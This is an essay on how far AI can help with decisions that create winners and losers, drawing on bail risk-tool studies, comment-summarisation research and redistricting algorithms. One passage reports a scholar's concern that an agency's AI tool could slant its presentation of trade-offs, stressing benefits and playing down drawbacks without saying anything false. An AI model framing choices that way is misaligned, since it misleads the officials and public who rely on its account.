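# The limits of AI assistance in legal and political decisions that create winners and losers

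## What a distributive decision is and what steps it contains

A distributive decision settles who gains and who loses, and leaves at least one party worse off than under another available option. Courts make such decisions when they divide a divorcing couple's property, legislatures when they cut a budget, and hospital systems when they rank patients for a scarce treatment. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to enter this work. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, cites surveys suggesting that most US federal judges already use AI tools in some capacity.

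How far AI can help depends on the part of the decision. A judge who awards the family home to one spouse has first considered some alternatives, guessed at their consequences, perhaps pressed the couple to settle, and accepted that one of them will lose. These are different kinds of work, and skill at one does not guarantee skill at another.

### Which decisions are distributive

Whether a tumour is malignant is a factual question. The answer may be terrible news, but it does not benefit one patient at another's expense, and whoever reads the slide correctly most often does the job best. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, argued similarly in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books that a patient who can get a more accurate reading from a machine has little reason to prefer a doctor just because the doctor is human. He added that success in law is much harder to measure.

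Which side of the road to drive on is a coordination problem. Drivers need to make the same choice and mostly do not mind which choice it is. (A country that already drives on the left and wants to switch does face a distributive decision, since somebody has to pay for buses with doors on the other side.)

Some decisions leave everyone better off. Suppose two patients each need a kidney, and each has a relative who is willing to donate but is a poor match. If each relative matches the other patient, a swap gives both patients a kidney. The families have little to disagree about, although the hospital has a lot to organise.

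Suppose one kidney becomes available from a donor who has died, and forty patients could use it. One patient gets the kidney and thirty-nine go on waiting. Facts matter a great deal, such as how well the tissue matches and how long each patient would live with and without the transplant. But ranking by expected years of life favours younger patients, ranking by time waited favours those who have waited longest, and no medical test can show which ranking is right. Officials usually make this choice in advance, when they write the ranking formula, and a computer later applies the formula to sort the list.

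A custody dispute between two fit parents is also distributive because each parent stands to lose time with the child, although American courts mostly ask what arrangement is in the child's best interests. In *Child Custody Revisited*, Mnookin (2014) returned to his 1975 analysis of that test and noted that some custody cases are easy. If only one home exposes the child to serious harm, the court has little to weigh, because people agree on what is very bad. More often, neither parent would endanger the child, and both offer advantages and drawbacks.

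Tax law does the same thing to millions of households at once. The Congressional Budget Office's *Distributional Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025) compares that year's American tax and spending law with the office's January 2025 projections. According to the office's summary, resources fall for households toward the bottom of the income distribution and rise for those in the middle and toward the top. The poorest tenth lose about $1,200 a year on average, or 3.1 percent of income, while the richest tenth gain about $13,600, or 2.7 percent, as reported by ThinkAdvisor (2025), a news site for financial advisers. Households in the middle gain $800 to $1,200. The law is distributive because Congress could have written one that treated the poorest tenth better.

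### The water example

To illustrate the economists' terms, suppose a river authority must choose among five plans for sharing water between a group of farmers and a town. The table shows each side's yearly gain in millions of dollars, compared with what it would have without an agreement.

| Plan | Farmers | Town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 12 |
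| D | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| E | −3 | 16 | 13 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Zero represents the farmers' position without a deal, so they may still have some water. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, likewise assigned zero to the outcome in which two bargainers fail to cooperate. In a divorce, the disagreement point is whatever a court would order. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, imagine a rule that gives every mother custody and every father two weekends a month. Neither parent would then sign a settlement that was worse for them than going to court.

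Nash assumed that neither bargainer could affect the other without the other's consent. Public authorities can often act without the consent of the people they affect. If the river authority has the legal power to impose a plan, it can choose E even if the farmers object, whereas a mediator would need both sides to sign.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from D to B is one because each side gains another million. Economists say that B dominates D, and nobody who knows these figures has a reason to pick D. A decision can also leave everyone better off than before and still be distributive. Moving from no agreement to A, B, C or D is a Pareto improvement, since both sides end up above zero, but the authority still has to pick one of them, and the farmers get 8 million under A but only 3 million under C.

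The Pareto frontier is the set of options from which no available change helps one party without hurting another. Here it consists of A, B, C and E. Across these four plans, in that order, the town's gain rises from 2 to 5 to 9 to 16, while the farmers' figure falls from 8 to 5 to 3 to −3. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, pointed out that an economy has indefinitely many such optimal positions, which differ in how they distribute wealth, and that some of them cannot be reached from a given starting position without harming someone. Moving from no agreement to Plan E, for example, would harm the farmers.

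This limits how useful the Pareto test is to a legislature or a court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* observes that most changes in public policy hurt some groups for the benefit of others, so the test generally gives no ranking. In the water case, it eliminates one of the five plans.

Economists wanted a test that would rank more than this, and in 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed one. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement is a change whose winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Plan E is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement over no agreement. The town gains 16 million and the farmers lose 3 million, so the town could compensate the farmers in full and keep 13 million. E is also an improvement over C, because moving from C to E gains the town 7 million and loses the farmers 6 million. E has the largest total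 of any plan, but it leaves the farmers worse off than no agreement would.

Kaldor's own example was the 1846 repeal of the English Corn Laws, which harmed landowners and helped people who bought bread. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, he thought that whether to actually compensate the landowners was a political question on which an economist could hardly pronounce. The test checks only whether the winners gain enough to cover the losers' losses, and someone else has to decide whether the winners keep that money. Under the 2025 tax law, the average household in the richest tenth could repay the $1,200 that the average household in the poorest tenth loses and still be about $12,400 ahead, but no such repayment takes place. If the winners did pay, that would be a different option, one that includes a side payment (money that one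 party hands over so that another will accept), and the farmers' entry under E would no longer be −3.

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test can also give contradictory results. When a change brings more of one good and less of another, the test can approve the change and then, from the new position, approve reversing it. The water example avoids this problem because its table counts everything in a single currency. A real river authority would also have to consider fish, jobs and the look of the valley, so it would have less reason to trust a single total.

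### Five steps

In 1975, Mnookin treated a custody ruling as a problem of rational choice. The judge would have to specify the possible outcomes, estimate how likely each one was, and place a value on each to compare them. Distributive decisions in general have two more steps, for a total of five, which are looking for a bargain that suits both parties and making the result binding.

Listing the options comes before the arithmetic. Someone had to think of plans A to E, and the frontier is drawn only from that list. If an engineer suggests storing winter floodwater, which would bring the farmers 6 million and the town 7 million, B drops off the frontier although nothing about B has changed.

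Predicting effects supplies the numbers in the table, so every entry is a forecast. The −3 under E might be −10 in a dry decade. Mnookin judged that psychologists in 2014 still could not accurately predict how different custody arrangements affect children in the long run, and that many made such claims anyway. The Congressional Budget Office carried out this step for the tax law by estimating who would gain and who would lose. Congress then decided to accept those losses.

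Finding bargains means looking for joint gain, the extra value that two parties create by trading what each cares about less for what each cares about more. Mnookin and Kornhauser give the example of a mother who accepts less time with the child in return for more money, a trade both parents prefer to what a court would have ordered. This search can move the parties from D to B. Once they are on the frontier, one side can gain only if the other loses.

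Weighing losses against gains requires a distributive weight, which is how much a gain or loss to one person counts against a gain or loss to another. With equal weights, E wins at 13 million. If each million the farmers gain or lose counts one and a half times as much, perhaps because they are much poorer, A scores 14 and E 11.5, though the forecasts are the same. Leaving the figures unadjusted is also a choice of weights because, as Hicks remarked, equal weights are just one possible system. Mnookin found the same problem in custody law, where even a judge with accurate predictions would have no agreed set of values for deciding which outcome was best for the child.

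Making the final choice means selecting one option and making it binding on the people affected. A professor could do all the other work on the river without changing anyone's share of the water. AI provides decision support when it informs a choice that a person still makes. The decision is delegated when a machine's output takes effect without a person deciding the case. The same software can be used either way, depending on what the institution does with its output.

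Real decisions do not go through these steps in order. A council member who is unwilling to defend the farmers' loss sends the engineers back for another plan, which then needs its own forecast. Officials choose which effects to forecast partly by what they already think matters. The expected final choice also affects bargaining long before it is made, because the parties negotiate with the likely court order in mind. Mnookin and Kornhauser cite estimates that probably fewer than 10 percent of American divorces involved a dispute contested in court. Mnookin did not suppose that his scheme described how judges think. He worried that a vague standard makes judges more likely to rely on gut feeling about the two people in front of them. The steps are still useful for identifying which part of the work a given machine is doing.

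### Three kinds of system that people call AI

The answer depends a good deal on the kind of software involved. In these debates, "AI" covers at least three kinds, and an argument that is sound for one can be wrong for another.

A rule-based program applies conditions that people wrote in advance. For example, it might pay a set amount to any household that has two children and an income below a certain line. The transplant list works this way if the computer only adds up points from a published formula. Such a program can apply its rule to a million cases, but the people who wrote it chose the distributive weights, whether or not they thought of them as weights.

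A predictive model estimates something unknown from patterns in past cases. According to Winter, bail is the most prominent American use of AI in judicial decisions. A bail model takes facts about a defendant, such as age and earlier arrests, and estimates the risk that the person will miss the court date or commit another offence. This is the prediction step. Setting the risk level above which the court detains people is a separate step, because it involves weighing the liberty of defendants who would have caused no trouble against harm to possible victims.

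A language model learns to continue a passage plausibly by training on a very large body of text, and further training makes it useful for answering requests in ordinary words. The University of Chicago Law School describes a federal appellate judge who asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful, though the point did not decide the case.

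According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, commentators who use the term "AI" often mean, at a minimum, software that finds patterns in data and then triggers actions or recommendations. Predictive models and language models fit that description, but a program that only applies hand-written rules does not, although people who object to "the algorithm" at a benefits office may well be objecting to such a program. The three are also used together, for instance when a language model explains a predictive model's score.

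Language models make the five steps easiest to confuse. A risk score is just a number, and someone still has to decide what to do about it. Given the river authority's problem, a language model will list plans, estimate their effects, suggest a trade and recommend that the farmers bear the loss, all in one answer and in the same tone.

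## Listing the options and showing who gains and who loses

The table for the river authority's five plans came ready-made, with two groups and a figure in every cell. Tabulation means producing such a table. It has four steps: generating options (plans A to E), removing the dominated ones (Plan D), dividing the population into groups (the farmers and the town), and entering each group's forecast gain or loss under each plan.

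In real decisions, the number of possible options can be enormous, and the evidence about who loses may be spread across hundreds of thousands of letters. The US Environmental Protection Agency's recent revision of its limit on fine particles in the air took three years, changed one number and involved 700,000 public comments, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). Current AI can do much of this reading and searching.

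### Reading the record

American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and answer the significant ones before the rule becomes final. Officials can learn from the comments that a rule would hurt people no one had considered. Machine learning has helped with these comments for years. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell, 2021) mentions its use on the mass of comments about the Federal Communications Commission's plan to roll back its net neutrality rules.

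Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) took this much further in *DOCKET*. They gathered 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies over ten years, grouped the near-identical form letters, and used language models to extract 13.6 million separate claims and match them to the provisions they concerned. An earlier researcher had matched about 1,200 comments in the net neutrality case to the agency's replies, and the new system recovered 88 percent of those matches. People who checked a sample of the models' labels accepted 95 percent of them.

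Language models are also good at telling which side a comment is on. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods a shop must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. Each model correctly identified support or opposition more than 90 percent of the time. The models did much worse at agreeing on a comment's main argument. All four agreed on 1.4 percent of the comments when they had to name the argument themselves, and on 30 percent when they chose from 17 categories written by experts. With those categories, the individual models' accuracy ranged from 41 to 70 percent.

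One convenience-store worker, for example, wrote that a fixed minimum of units on display would leave perishable food to spoil. One model labeled this comment as inventory waste, and the others labeled it as a burden on small shops. Neither label is wrong, but an official who reads only the labels might leave small shopkeepers out after seeing the first and give them their own column after seeing the second.

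*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 written opinions about ten public questions and found that the summaries systematically under-represented minority views. This is a serious fault when the aim is to show who gains and who loses, since a policy can easily put a heavy loss on a small group. A view's position in the input may also matter, because language models use long inputs unevenly and tend to miss information in the middle. For this reason, *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) examines whether a politician's place in the speaking order affects what a summary includes.

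Models draft alternatives quickly, but they mostly suggest small changes to the original proposal. Spangher's team gave several models 558 real proposals and asked how each should change. Of GPT-5 mini's suggestions, 86 percent were modifications and 5 percent opposed the proposal, compared with 44 and 30 percent of the human comments. A list of options drawn up with such a model would include many variants of the first plan, but might omit the option of dropping it.

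Only 18 to 30 percent of the claims, depending on the model, matched something a real commenter had said. When a model and a commenter addressed the same point, most models' claims agreed most often with those of government bodies and least often with those of labour unions. Other commenters also tended to disagree with unions, but less than the models did. About three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6 percent of the models' claims. GPT-5, from 2025, was the newest model tested and agreed with the unions more often than its predecessors did. It agreed with them 61 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for GPT-4o mini. However, its claims matched human ones no more often than the earlier models' claims did.

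### Searching for district maps

Drawing electoral districts is a well-developed case of searching a very large set of options. A map-drawing program treats a state as a network in which each small area is a point and a line joins each pair of neighbours. A map divides the points into connected districts with roughly equal populations. There are far too many maps to examine each one (*Census Dual Graphs*, 2026), so programs take a random walk through them.

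Early redistricting programs moved one area at a time from one district to another. A newer method, recombination, merges two districts and draws a random tree of links that connects all their areas without forming a loop. It then cuts one link to split the tree into two parts of about equal population, which become the new districts. The program repeats the process with another pair. *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025) used this method for New Hampshire, with an added weighting to reduce the number of split towns. To judge whether the program had run long enough, the researchers checked whether runs from different starting maps produced the same range of results.

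A rule-based program with some randomness can do all of this without a language model. It can examine far more maps than a person could.

Campion, Fenlon and colleagues (2026), in *Constituency Optimisation Through Hamiltonian Representation Of Mandates (COTHROM)*, applied a related method to Ireland, where an independent commission draws the constituencies by hand. Irish law asks for the same ratio of representatives to people throughout the country, and for constituencies that avoid crossing county lines, in each case as far as practicable. It does not rank the two goals. The program gives every map a penalty score:

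H = J₁H₁ + J₂H₂ + …

Each H measures how badly the map misses one goal, and each J is the weight on that goal. A computer can search for a map with a low score, but Campion and colleagues call the choice of weights a normative question and leave it open. They vary the weights and look for the Pareto frontier among the law's goals instead of among the parties. In County Cork, their maps did better than the existing boundaries on population balance and compactness across a range of weights.

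The team still had to decide what counts as crossing a county line. They first counted breaches, but the resulting maps did not respect county boundaries well, so they switched to counting the areas outside a constituency's main county. They say they would need to work with the commission to validate one measure over another.

### Caputo's proposal

Caputo, a law scholar, proposes a similar division of labour for American government, in which AI lays out the hardest choices and public bodies make them. He sorts agency decisions into three types. Routine cases, such as benefit claims, have fairly definite criteria, and AI can probably help a good deal with them. Technical rules, such as air-quality standards, mix evidence with judgement, and AI can make the record easier to check. The third type involves trade-offs between values, such as drug safety and patients' access to drugs. For these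 decisions, he wants AI to set out the trade-offs, identify who wins and loses under each alternative, and present the choice in terms that democratic institutions can evaluate.

One of his examples is a tool for Congress. When an agency concludes that a rule's benefits exceed its costs, a member's staff could ask what that conclusion depends on. The tool would list the value the agency put on a life saved, the rate at which it discounted future harm, and its assumption about what would happen without the rule. It would also show how the answer changes under other assumptions. The discount rate alone can determine whether the benefits exceed the costs. A harm of $100 million fifty years from now counts as about $23 million today at 3 percent a year, and as about $3.4 million at 7 percent. A rule that costs $10 million and prevents that harm is therefore worth its cost only at the 3 percent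 rate.

Caputo sees a risk of "values laundering" if an AI system claims to resolve such a trade-off without human participation, because a choice about who should lose would pass for a neutral calculation. He notes that critics have said much the same about scientific advisers. He also worries that the agency running the tool could stress benefits, play down drawbacks and describe alternatives unfavorably without saying anything false. His remedies include a legal duty to present credible alternatives with the best arguments for them, and outside review of samples of the tool's answers.

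The proposal is sensible, but value judgments can affect the table of winners and losers even before any person or machine recommends a plan.

### Splitting a column

Under Plan C the farmers gain 3 million and the town gains 9 million, but some of the town's residents could still lose. Suppose the town has two districts. The hillside district gains 11 million, while the riverside district loses 2 million because the new pumping station lowers its wells. The town's total is still 9 million. With similar splits for the other plans, the table might look like this.

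| Plan | Farmers | Hillside | Riverside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | −3 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 11 | −2 | 12 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| E | −3 | 17 | −1 | 13 |

The original totals have not changed. Plans A, B, C and D were all Pareto improvements over no agreement when the table had two columns, but with three, only B and D are. Plan D is also no longer dominated, because it is the best plan on the list for the riverside district. The authority had removed it because B was better for both sides. Anyone who removes dominated options before deciding which groups to include can discard the plan that one group would have chosen.

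Dividing households into smaller groups would reveal more losers, since some riverside households have deeper wells than others. Almost any large plan hurts at least one household, but a council cannot use a table with a separate column for each of forty thousand households. Somebody has to decide which differences to show, such as district, income, age, race, or whether a household rents or owns. For example, the Congressional Budget Office averaged the effects of the 2025 tax law by income, so its figures do not show which households within the poorest tenth came out ahead. Software can try thousands of groupings and report which ones hide the largest losses, but choosing which of those losses to show requires a value judgement.

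### Who controls the list

Agenda power is the ability to steer a result by choosing the options or the order of votes. Suppose the farmers, the hillside and the riverside each have one vote on the authority's board, and the board has shortlisted plans A, B and C. Each member votes for whichever plan is better for its own group. A beats B with the votes of the farmers and the hillside, B beats C with the votes of the farmers and the riverside, and C beats A with the votes of the hillside and the riverside.

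A majority of the board prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the chair can decide which plan wins by choosing the order of the votes. If the board votes on two plans first and then puts the winner against the third, the third plan wins. The chair could also leave a plan off the list. Without A, the board chooses B. Without B, it chooses C, and without C, it chooses A.

When people vote by majority on proposals that differ in two or more respects, usually no proposal beats all the others. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a chain of majority votes can then lead from any starting point to any outcome, even one that every voter likes less than the starting point. Whoever sets the agenda can choose the chain if they know the voters' preferences. The theorem assumes that people vote for the option they prefer at each step without looking ahead. Real voters do look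 ahead, and legislatures restrict amendments, so the agenda setter has less power in practice. Software that predicted votes well and searched long sequences of proposals could make that power easier to use.

American redistricting law gives states a related kind of control over which options count. Challengers who claim that a state's map gives minority voters less opportunity to elect their preferred candidates usually offer an alternative map. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted a stricter test for these challenges. One reason the majority gave was that experts can now generate thousands or even millions of maps. Challengers may not use race in drawing their map, and it must meet all the state's legitimate goals, including political ones such as a target balance between the parties. The Louisiana challengers failed partly because their map put a Republican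 member of Congress, whom the state wanted to protect, in a mostly Democratic district.

Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* objects that the ruling defines voters' opportunity as whatever results from the state's criteria. Challengers can now search for maps as widely as the state can, but a map helps them only if it also meets the state's goals.

### Would competing tools expose the omissions?

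Defenders of AI-generated tables can reply that nobody has to rely on a single tool. A union, a farmers' group and an opposition party can each run a different model on the same record, and their tables may include losers that the agency's table omits.

Najera and colleagues recommend running several models and having a person read the comments the models disagree on. Asking one model for several viewpoints also helps. When Spangher and colleagues had GPT-5 write as seven kinds of stakeholder, the share of human claims it covered rose from 38 to 60 percent, though mostly because it wrote several times as much.

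But comparing models only reveals what at least one of them has identified. In a closer study of 40 comments, Najera's team showed a human reader all the models' labels and invited revisions. Nine of the reader's revised labels matched none that the models had first proposed, though the number is rough because there was only one reader. A bigger worry is that several tools that learned from similar text may well leave out the same people. Four of the five models in the DOCKET test agreed least with unions, and neglecting minority views was a consistent weakness among the 18 models that summarised opinions.

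It isn't safe to have another general-purpose model do the checking either. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, such models graded summaries, and the correlation between their scores and human readers' scores never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A small model trained on human ratings did better, at about 0.48. Caputo expects well-funded parties to buy better systems, though he thinks ordinary people might still gain more because they start with so little help.

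Competing tools help most when an omission is accidental. With the authority's data and a chatbot, a riverside resident could probably find the missing 2 million in an afternoon. Getting Plan D back on the list is harder because the authority can refuse. The resident would need some legal means of putting pressure on the authority, such as the American rule that agencies must answer significant comments, though that rule requires only a reply.

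## Predicting what each option would do

The riverside district's loss of 2 million under Plan C is a forecast, like every other figure in the table. Somebody had to estimate how far the new pumps would lower the wells and what that would cost. People have used statistical methods to make such forecasts for about a century, and much of the best evidence about them comes from American bail hearings, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail.

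### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb distinguish two things a decision-maker needs. Prediction uses known information to estimate the probability of each possible state of the world, θ. Judgment, in their special sense, means working out the payoff, u(x, θ), of taking each action x in each state.

Their example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knew the payment was fraudulent, it would refuse. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how costly it is to turn away an honest customer and to pay a thief. A better fraud model would not measure either cost. Software might report that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6 percent chance of being benign and a 33.3 percent chance of being malignant, but the doctor still has to compare the harm of an unnecessary biopsy with the harm of a missed cancer.

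Agrawal and his co-authors assumed that only people could supply these payoffs. A current language model will produce some if asked, and they may be good enough for a bank, because it bears much of the cost of either mistake. A bail judge, though, weighs a defendant's liberty against the safety of strangers, and the people on each side would probably suggest different payoffs.

### The threshold for detention

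Let p be the probability that a defendant, if released, will miss a court date or commit a crime. Let H be the harm of a wrongful release, and L the harm of needlessly detaining someone who would have caused no trouble. Releasing the defendant has an expected harm of pH, and detention has an expected harm of (1 − p)L. Detention is the less harmful choice when

pH > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to p > L/(L + H).

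Suppose one judge considers a wrongful release four times as bad as a needless detention. Then H = 4 and L = 1, and the threshold is 1/5, or 0.20. If another judge considers a needless detention twice as bad as a wrongful release, then H = 1 and L = 2, and the threshold is 2/3, or about 0.67.

Both judges accept a forecast that a defendant has a 40 percent risk. The first judge calculates an expected harm of 1.6 for release and 0.6 for detention, and so detains the defendant. The second calculates 0.4 for release and 1.2 for detention, and so releases the defendant.

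Better prediction would reduce this disagreement. The two judges disagree only about defendants whose risk is between 20 and 67 percent, so they would rarely disagree if a model could sort everyone into near-certain offenders and near-certain non-offenders. But the formula counts no harm from jailing someone who would have offended. If detention does harm L to everyone who is detained, its expected harm is L regardless of the defendant's risk, and the threshold becomes L/H. The first judge's threshold rises to 25 percent, while the second judge, who considers jail worse than the offence it prevents, would never detain anyone, so even with a perfect forecast they would disagree about detaining someone who was certain to offend.

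The people who design a risk tool often choose its threshold on the judge's behalf. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, call this choice normative rather than empirical. The choice also affects judges' decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 percent. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the increase occurred even though the risk predictions had not changed.

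### From a simulation to field trials

The best-known bail study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), simulated what would have happened if a program trained on past New York City cases had chosen whom to release. At best, the program could have cut crime (here mostly failure to appear in court) by 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by 41.9 percent without increasing crime. The judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48 percent. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, and often released high-risk people whose latest charge was minor.

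The two headline figures are the ends of a range. Somebody has to decide how much of the improvement goes to defendants who would otherwise be jailed and how much goes to the courts and the public.

These estimates are hard to make because no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Using the outcomes of released defendants with similar records may be misleading, because the judge may have jailed this defendant for something that is not in the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

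Kleinberg's team used the fact that cases go to judges at random and that some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants and a lenient one releases 90. Since the two groups of defendants are alike on average, the lenient judge's cases show what happens when another 20 people go free. Neither judge releases the last 10, so the researchers tried several assumptions about what those defendants would have done if released.

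Later work on the same data assumed less about what the judges wanted. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Ashesh Rambachan estimated in 2024 that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm make the decisions where those mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether it was also better to let the algorithm make all the decisions depended on how one valued the different outcomes.

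Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. It compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants, so that a judge's leniency did not count as a mistake. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 percent, and nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had overridden the algorithm at random.

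The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight than their colleagues to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group is about six people.

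Most risk tools in use are simpler than the program in the New York simulation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy. The measure is the chance that a tool rates a random defendant who goes on to offend as riskier than a random one who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5, so these tools are informative, but they misrank roughly three in ten such pairs.

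One widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, calculates risk scores from a defendant's age and criminal history. Each jurisdiction uses its own framework to turn the scores into a recommendation. Two randomised trials have tested what happens when judges see the results.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge made bail decisions with and without a tool's recommendations. The judge agreed with the tool about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but made no fewer mistakes. The tool alone did worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble without it. A language model alone also did worse than the judge, but the model dates from 2024 or earlier, so this result is weak evidence about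 current models.

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 cases from a trial in four Utah counties. The judges were harsher than the tool. In 52.7 percent of cases where they did not see its score, they required cash bail although the tool would have recommended release. The figure fell to 46.1 percent when they saw the score. Judges did better with the tool if one thinks cash bail does a lot of harm, but if one thinks it does little, the advantage can disappear or reverse.

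The studies suggest that a good algorithm can predict misconduct better than most judges, but that giving judges a score has changed little so far. Their findings differ on whether the tools already in use outperform judges, and the answer seems to vary with the tool and the courthouse.

### What a risk score leaves out

The usual bail score estimates the chance of trouble if the court releases a defendant without cash bail, but not how much cash bail would reduce that chance. Suppose two defendants each have a 40 percent risk, and bail would reduce the first one's risk to 10 percent but leave the second one's unchanged. They have the same score, but requiring bail of the second would burden that defendant without reducing the risk.

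Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four types: those who would be rearrested with or without cash bail, those who would not be rearrested in either case, those who would be rearrested only without it, and those who would be rearrested only with it. Nobody can observe which type a particular person is, because each defendant receives only one decision. With enough cases, though, researchers can estimate a policy's average results under different assumptions about how harmful each outcome is. The best simple bail policy the team calculated for Utah required more cash bail than judges now do under some assumptions and less under others.

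The outcome in the data may also differ from the one that matters. Courts care about crime, but the records show arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. Missed court dates are easier to count reliably.

Judges may also care about things the score isn't meant to predict. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* cites an estimate that detention costs a defendant about $30,000 in lost earnings and government benefits. Under bail law, judges are supposed to concentrate on the risk of misconduct, so it is fairly reasonable to treat their decisions as forecasts. Sentencing is different because judges also have to consider punishment and mercy.

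According to a study discussed in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), strict adherence to Virginia's sentencing tool would have made prison less likely overall but lengthened young defendants' sentences relative to other people's. Young people reoffend more often, so risk tools give them higher scores, but many judges consider youth a reason for mercy. A researcher who treated every lenient sentence for a 19-year-old as a failed prediction would misread those judges.

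Some of the judges' other motives are less admirable. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct barely changed.

### Lawsuits and policies

Bail is unusually well suited to prediction, more so than lawsuits or policies, because the outcomes are simple, there are many cases, and the results arrive within months or a few years.

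Researchers have been forecasting court decisions with statistical models since at least 2004, when one team compared a model of the US Supreme Court with human legal experts. *Predicting Brazilian Court Decisions*, from 2022, lists later results ranging from 59 percent accuracy for the Supreme Court of the Philippines to 93 percent for Turkish tax cases. These figures are hard to compare. One Brazilian data set of corruption cases contained 158 acquittals and 31 convictions, so a program that always predicted acquittal would have been right 84 percent of the time. The data set also excluded cases without a clear finding of guilt or innocence.

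The same problem is worse for rare events. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, if fewer than 5 percent of defendants reoffend, a model that never predicts an offence is more than 95 percent accurate. It would be useless for deciding whom to detain. A river authority estimating the chance of a dam failure may also have no past failures on that river to learn from.

The outcomes of most lawsuits are secret because almost all cases settle, usually on confidential terms (Celona, Heggemann and Seiver, 2025, *Making Legal Decisions and Managing Legal Risks in an AI World*). In one vendor's own demonstration, only 3 of 149 relevant cases had gone to trial. Those three are probably unusual, because two sides that can both foresee the verdict have a good reason to settle. This is the selective labels problem again, except that here the parties decide which outcomes become visible.

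Celona and colleagues looked for evidence that lawyers were using AI to forecast litigation as vendors described, and found little or none. Celona works for a decision-analysis firm, and the paper recommends decision analysis instead, so its conclusion about AI deserves some caution. AI has also improved a great deal since early 2025. A stronger model can read the filings better, but it still cannot learn from unpublished settlement terms.

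Policy forecasts raise a different problem because they require knowing what a policy would cause. In a 2015 paper on prediction and policy, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues compared taking an umbrella with paying for a rain dance. The umbrella decision only requires knowing how likely rain is, but the dance decision requires knowing whether dancing causes rain. Past data can be excellent for predicting rain and still be of very little help in working out whether dancing causes it.

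Many policy choices require forecasting both conditions the policy won't change and how people will respond to it. A river authority can forecast next summer's rainfall from old records because no plan will change the weather. Forecasting the effect of a plan that cuts some farmers' water is harder. Those farmers may drill wells, plant different crops or sell their land, and the old records describe how they behaved under the old rules.

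Even a good model goes out of date. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because people's behaviour changes. Medical risk formulas may stay the same for decades, although they lose their value within years. Celona and colleagues expect AI forecasts to work well where the data are good, the system is stable and there are many outcomes to predict.

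A large new policy often does not meet the last two conditions. The Utah researchers could give judges the score for some defendants, withhold it for others and compare the results, but Congress cannot test the 2025 tax law on half the country's economy. Its forecasters have to rely on a theory of how people will respond, and an AI system making the same forecast would too.

### When the forecast becomes the decision

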